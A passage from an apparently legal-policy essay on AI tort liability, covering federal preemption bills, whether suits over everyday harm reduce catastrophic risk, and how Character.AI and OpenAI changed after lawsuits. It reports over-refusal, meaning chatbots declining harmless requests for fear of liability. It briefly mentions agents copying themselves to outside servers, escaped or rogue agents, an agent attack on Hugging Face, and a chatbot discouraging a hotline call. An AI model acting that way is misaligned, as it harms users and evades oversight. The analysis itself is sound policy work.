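The draft most favourable to plaintiffs is the Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that it would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. They could claim for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and would not have to prove that a safer alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would also repeal Section 230 after two years. It would override some state AI laws, but its savings clause covers "a body of common law", meaning law made by judges, so ordinary tort claims would survive.

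In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive. A state law like Rhode Island's H 5224, which would create strict liability only for very large models, would be much more vulnerable to preemption.

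Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of its terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September, so its effect on tort claims was undecided.

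The bill's effect would depend most on who can enforce the duty of care and what counts as a state AI law. If only the government can enforce the duty, victims gain no new claim, and they would be worse off than before if the bill also barred their state claims. An override limited to AI statutes would leave negligence claims intact, though it might remove California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

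Anthropic's draft federal bill, whose confidential text Politico published on 16 October, raises the same question. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that it admitted was "not precise enough". The bill's effect on tort claims therefore depends on the new wording. Anthropic opposed a liability shield in Illinois, and a clear savings clause in its own bill would be consistent with that position.

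| Proposal | Would ordinary state tort claims survive? |
|---|---|
| Bessent and Sacks's reliance on existing law | Yes |
| Blackburn draft | Yes, under its savings clause |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft | Probably |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided |
| Anthropic draft | Undecided until Anthropic revises it |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills not passed by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cruz's likely successor is the committee's senior Democrat, who released the October framework on catastrophic AI risks.

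Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that many members of the new Congress want stronger AI rules, but the administration prefers light regulation and might veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this split as a chance for a modest compromise.

An explicit liability shield looks unlikely for now, because Bessent has rejected one and leading Democrats want more liability. The greater danger to victims is a clause broadly overriding state law in a safety bill that both parties like. State tort law continues to apply unless Congress overrides it.

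### Is any shield worth having?

The best argument for a shield is that unlimited liability for an event nobody can measure may keep useful products off the market. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the business. In 1986 Congress sent most claims to a no-fault programme funded by a tax on vaccines, and the courts later settled that victims could not sue over a vaccine's design.

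Unlike SB 3444, that shield came with safety testing by regulators before sale and a programme that pays people who are injured. Vaccine injuries are also rare and fairly well understood, so officials can work out how large the tax should be. If uncertainty about AI is the problem, a cap with compulsory insurance would limit a developer's losses and still leave money for victims.

Supporters of a shield also want a single national standard. Fifty sets of testing and reporting rules would be expensive to follow, especially if they conflicted, but Congress could replace them without changing tort law. Carmakers follow one set of federal safety standards and still face suits in every state, where juries can award damages but rarely order a redesign. Verdicts that differ between states create uncertainty, but a company that sells nationwide can usually meet the strictest state's standard everywhere.

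The argument about safety plans is weaker than it was a few years ago, when a legislature that could not force developers to publish their plans might reasonably have offered them something in return. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a shield like SB 3444 would reward them for something they already have to do.

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models, because doing so could create evidence for plaintiffs. A shield might still encourage them to investigate, but a much narrower protection could do the same. After an air crash, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause out of any damages suit, but victims can prove the same facts with other evidence. Congress could treat official reports on AI incidents the same way without taking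 away anyone's right to sue.

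## Whether suits over everyday harm also lower catastrophic risk

Tort suits over everyday harm could make a catastrophe less likely even if no court ever awards damages for one, because some precautions against suicides, frauds and break-ins might also prevent much worse harm. How much this protects the public depends on which precautions reduce both kinds of risk and whether companies choose them.

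### Which precautions overlap

Developers' safety measures fall roughly into three groups:

- Some mainly reduce everyday harm, such as age checks, parental controls and messages that give the number of a crisis line. They do almost nothing to stop an adult who wants to build a weapon.
- Some mainly reduce catastrophic risk, such as protecting model weights from theft and screening for requests for help with weapons. They prevent few of the injuries that people currently sue over.
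- Some reduce both, such as monitoring agents, testing models before release, and having staff who can shut a system down quickly after an incident. Monitoring that catches an agent emptying a customer's bank account might also catch one copying itself to an outside server.

Even when a measure such as testing before launch reduces both everyday and catastrophic harm, the work for each overlaps only partly. A test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager does not measure whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. But a company that runs the first kind of test needs people who can design evaluations and managers who will delay a launch when the results are bad, and the same people can do this for tests of catastrophic risk.

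OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, a weakness that bears on both everyday and catastrophic harm. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules. A patient criminal could exploit the same weakness, and it might also affect an agent that works for days, because the agent builds up a very long record.

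OpenAI later gave its models short summaries of earlier warning signs. On GPT-5.5 Instant, it found that safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others. Preventing suicide and preventing violence therefore overlap, but the overlap may not extend to biological weapons, because someone seeking help with a pathogen can pose as a student and show no warning signs.

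### An illustrative example

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. They are based on the assumptions that a measure saves the developer as much in claims as it prevents in everyday harm, and that the developer ignores the risk of catastrophe because it could not pay the damages.

| Measure | Cost | Claims avoided | Expected catastrophic loss avoided | Net gain to developer | Net gain to society |
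|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age checks and crisis messages | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Security for model weights | 50 | 5 | 400 | −45 | 355 |
| 3. Monitoring of agents | 40 | 50 | 200 | 10 | 210 |

Under ordinary liability, the developer buys the age checks and the monitoring but not the security, which is worth the most to society. Suits over everyday harm therefore reduce expected catastrophic loss by $200 million but leave another $400 million that the developer could have prevented.

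The monitoring is only just worth buying, because it pays for itself only if the developer expects to pay at least 80 per cent of the claims against it. At 70 per cent, monitoring would save $35 million and cost $40 million, so the developer would drop it. The developer would keep the age checks, which would still save $21 million and cost $10 million. A law that let developers escape a quarter of everyday claims would therefore lead the developer to drop the monitoring, which would also increase the expected loss from catastrophe by $200 million, even if the law didn't mention catastrophes.

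The developer might also find a cheaper way to avoid the same claims. Suppose a $15 million filter would prevent the same $50 million of everyday harm as the monitoring but do nothing about catastrophe. The developer would gain $35 million from the filter and only $10 million from the monitoring, so it would buy the filter. Adding the monitoring would then save it nothing more in claims. Everyday suits therefore reduce catastrophic risk only if the precaution that saves the developer the most in everyday claims, after subtracting its cost, also helps prevent catastrophe.

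The developer needs some other incentive to buy weight security. It would do so if it had to bear 11.25 per cent of the expected catastrophic loss, because that share of $400 million is $45 million, the amount by which the security's cost exceeds its savings in claims. A regulator could also require the security.

### When one task draws effort from another

A company's safety staff may not have time for all of these measures, so work on one may take time from another. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

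A simple version applies to an AI developer. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be its effort to prevent everyday harm and *e*<sub>2</sub> its effort to prevent catastrophe. It gains *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> for each unit of effort, and chooses the efforts that maximise

*s*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> − ½(*e*<sub>1</sub>² + *e*<sub>2</sub>²) − *k* *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>

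The number *k*, between −1 and 1, represents how much work on one task raises the cost of work on the other. When the developer does some of both, its effort to prevent catastrophe is

*e*<sub>2</sub> = (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *k* *s*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *k*²)

If *k* is 0.5 and both rewards are 2, the developer puts 1.33 units of effort into each task. If new lawsuits raise the reward for preventing everyday harm from 2 to 3, effort on everyday harm doubles to 2.67. Effort on catastrophe halves to 0.67, although the reward for preventing catastrophe hasn't changed.

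If *k* is zero, the tasks don't interfere with each other, and the lawsuits don't change effort on catastrophe. If *k* is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, as when both use the same monitoring tools. With *k* at −0.5, the same lawsuits raise effort on catastrophe from 4 to 4.67. So the disagreement over whether everyday suits help or hurt is largely about the sign of *k*.

Lawsuits over everyday harm probably draw resources away from work on catastrophic risk in some teams but not in others. The leading developers can raise enough money to pay for both kinds of safety work, but experienced researchers, computing power for tests and time in the last weeks before a launch are scarcer. Hiring child psychologists after a lawsuit takes nobody away from protecting a company's model weights, but moving researchers from studying deception in models to working on crisis conversations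 leaves fewer people working on catastrophic risk.

Diversion also requires that the company was already working to prevent catastrophe, perhaps because its staff cared or a regulator required it. If *s*<sub>2</sub> is zero, there is little effort to lose. Market pressure may add to the imbalance, since customers can take their business elsewhere and outsiders cannot. Customers and plaintiffs would then push companies toward the same kind of safety. Trout adds that the race for market share distorts how AI companies divide their research spending.

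Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer may do best by weakening the reward for the measurable task. For AI, that would mean denying damages to bereaved families in the hope that companies would work harder to prevent catastrophe. Strengthening the reward for preventing catastrophe makes more sense.

### What Character.AI changed

Chatbot companies are the best available test of whether suits change an AI developer's conduct. Megan Garcia's suit became public on 23 October 2024. That day Character.AI announced better filtering for minors and a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company must have started work on these features earlier, though it may have known that a suit was coming.

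The changes left serious gaps. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). One character tried to talk a reporter out of contacting a suicide hotline.

In December 2024 another suit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Character.AI responded by announcing a separate model for users under 18, with stricter filters, The Jordan Times reported. On 29 October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks, according to Fortune (2025).

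News organisations gave different reasons for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cites pressure from lawmakers as well as the lawsuits, while KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* cites political pressure and news reports. Both accounts are plausible, since California had enacted a law on companion chatbots earlier that month and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

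Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Even everyday harm can therefore contribute to the failure of a substantial start-up. The company's founders had left for Google two months before Garcia sued. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, so the technology may outlast the business that the suits were meant to deter.

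### What OpenAI changed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The company's main announcements around and after that date were:

- Early August 2025: reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and work on detecting distress (OpenAI).
- 26 August 2025: the admission about long conversations, and a promise of parental controls.
- 2 September 2025: a plan to release parental controls within a month and send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).
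- 27 October 2025: a model update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
- 27 February 2026: new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and plans to let adults name a trusted contact, in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
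- 18 August 2026: a separate version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17, in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The August 2025 admission followed press coverage of the Raines' suit (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). OpenAI wrote that it had planned to publish more after its next major update but that recent cases made it important to do so sooner. The September post described the work as already under way. If both statements are right, the suit sped up changes that were coming anyway. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying the changes were already planned, since admitting that a lawsuit had prompted a safeguard might suggest that the company should have added it earlier.

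Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the suit, and no similar company escaped both suits and publicity to serve as a comparison. Publicity alone can lead a company to change its product. In December 2021, Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a phone charger. Haykel writes that Amazon quickly blocked such answers after news coverage, and he mentions no lawsuit.

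A suit can also influence a company through publicity. Garcia's claim gave journalists and legislators a named child and a detailed complaint, and the company might have responded to their attention even if it never expected to pay much in damages. That would still be an effect of tort law, but it depends on a victim whom people can picture, so it gives a company less reason to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

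The effect on children's safety is uncertain too. OpenAI estimates users' ages but does not verify them, and parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT's teen version an "unacceptable risk", saying it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026). The evidence for Character.AI is slightly more encouraging. After the company added safeguards, a journalist could not reproduce the behaviour alleged in a Kentucky lawsuit, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*.

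Nearly all these changes protect users, especially children, and would do little against a catastrophe. The work on long conversations is the main exception. Suits by people other than users may do more. *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit. Such claims give developers a reason to watch for people planning violence. But OpenAI already had a team reviewing such conversations in August 2025, before those families sued, and could refer imminent threats to the police.

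### What studies of other industries found

Better evidence comes from industries in which the law changed in some places but not others. The closest parallel to a developer whose customer hurts a stranger may be a bar that serves a drunk driver. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder (1991) studied Texas, where two prominent suits against alcohol servers began in 1983 and 1984. They compared Texas with other states on single-vehicle night-time injury crashes, which often involve alcohol. These crashes fell 6.5 per cent after the first suit and a further 5.3 per cent after the second. The study supports the idea that suppliers respond to liability for their customers' conduct, but it covers only two suits in one state, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

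Research on drivers themselves is divided. Between 1970 and 1998, some US states adopted no-fault laws, which restricted injured people's right to sue and had their own insurers pay them instead. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used data on every state from that period and estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. An earlier RAND study by David Loughran found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

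The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, and much of it is discouraging. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater malpractice liability was not associated with better care. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability. One of the best-designed studies, by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), relies on a rule that American service members treated in military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, while their families can. When military hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian hospitals, where anyone could sue. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent without measurably harming patients.

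Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) compared five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. They found that preventable complications in hospitals gradually became more common where the caps applied.

Doctors may also respond less to liability than AI developers would. Malpractice insurance pays most awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. A developer that pays its own claims has more to lose. It also controls the behaviour of every copy of its model, whereas a hospital has to influence hundreds of staff.

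Removing liability can make people safer when potential victims can protect themselves. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared aircraft on either side of the age limit and found that losing the right to sue was associated with a 13.6 per cent fall in the probability of an accident, presumably because owners and pilots took more care. These aircraft had already been built, so the study could not measure whether liability improves design. The finding might apply to a business that can supervise its own AI agent, but strangers harmed by the agent cannot supervise it.

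None of these studies measures rare disasters, which happen too seldom to study easily. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) came closer by studying industries that exposed workers to carcinogens, where enormous claims might arrive decades later. They estimated that attempts to evade liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Companies apparently moved dangerous work into firms with few assets to lose. Most small firms can't afford to train a frontier model, but a large developer could still leave the riskiest uses of its agents to them.

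The evidence as a whole suggests that liability can change conduct, most clearly when a company controls the risk and itself pays for the harm, but the effects are often a few per cent and sometimes too small to detect. An effect of that size is worthwhile when harms are frequent, but a policy that reduced a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 6 per cent would still leave a 0.94 per cent chance.

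### Documents and expertise

Suits can also help by making companies disclose what they know. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. During her parents' suit, an engineer working for their lawyer discovered that General Motors had redesigned the car's ignition switch without changing its part number, which had helped to hide the defect. In 2014 the company recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 claims for deaths.

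Oberoi reports that Kentucky's suit has similarly made public some of Character.AI's conversations from 2025, which had been redacted from the original complaint. For catastrophic risk, the useful documents would be test results, records of agents acting outside their instructions, and messages showing why managers overruled a warning. Plaintiffs can demand these documents only if they are relevant to an ordinary claim. A family suing over a suicide would struggle to get a developer's research on pathogens, but a company suing over a break-in might well get the developer's records of how it contains agents.

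Industries, as well as courts, can learn from liability claims. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. In one analysis of about 1,100 of them, reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Anaesthetists had by then begun adopting standard monitoring, and their speciality became much safer, although better drugs and equipment also contributed. Insurers and courts could assemble a similar record of how AI agents fail, provided that insurers cover those failures.

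Suits over everyday harm also give judges experience. The California judge handling the coordinated suits against OpenAI will have to learn how developers monitor conversations, change a model's behaviour and decide when to release it. That knowledge would help in a case about an escaped agent, but much less in estimating the chance of an epidemic. A confidential settlement could also end the proceedings before anyone outside them learned much.

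### Hidden incidents and avoided tests

Ramakrishnan worries that the same power to demand documents will lead developers to avoid investigating their own models. Suppose a $5 million test has a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would avoid $150 million in future claims, but the test report would add $200 million to what the company owes people whom the fault has already hurt. The test would save the company an expected $30 million but cost it $45 million, made up of $5 million for the test and an expected $40 million in extra damages. The company therefore does better not to run it, even though the test would spare future victims an expected $30 million in harm.

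Negligence law only partly corrects the incentive to avoid testing. A company can lose a suit solely because it never tested its agents, but it is much harder for a plaintiff to prove what a test would have found than to produce a damning report. Avoiding tests is especially dangerous when the risk is catastrophic, because the same test might have found a fault that had not yet harmed anyone.

Lawsuits can discourage honesty about incidents in the same way. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI also raise concerns about rogue agents, citing the company's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers may decide to publish less. The states could reply that a company shouldn't escape a suit by confessing, and that Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

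Hospitals provide some evidence that disclosing errors need not be ruinous. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. But the study covered one system and had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. The result also may not apply to AI companies, which deal with far more people and will never meet most of them.

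Haykel considers offering developers a safe harbour in return for audits and disclosure, which would give them less reason to hide anything. But in the three-measure example, immunity would also remove the developer's only reason to buy the monitoring, and $200 million of protection against catastrophe would be lost. Haykel also notes that the most dangerous developers may not join a voluntary scheme. A law requiring tests and incident reports would address concealment more directly and leave liability claims in place.

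### Refusing harmless requests

Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that do patients little good, which may partly explain the 5 per cent difference in spending that Frakes and Gruber found. A chatbot company might likewise refuse requests that are almost certainly harmless. According to OpenAI, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If a cautious filter wrongly cut off one in a thousand of them, it would affect 900,000 people a week. Few of them would sue over an unhelpful answer, but a family could sue over a death, so liability gives the company more reason to refuse too much than too little.

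Better detection can reduce this drawback. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries that improved its responses to threats of violence and suicide. Blunter measures carry more risk. An expert interviewed by KQED warned parents that teenagers attached to Character.AI's chatbots could be vulnerable when they suddenly lost access.

Users can also switch to less cautious models. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects some teenagers to move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Adults can also switch when a model refuses them, and may choose an open-weight model that they can run privately, where no developer can monitor its use. Most of these people would be harmless, but a company that refuses too much also loses the ability to monitor the few who are not.
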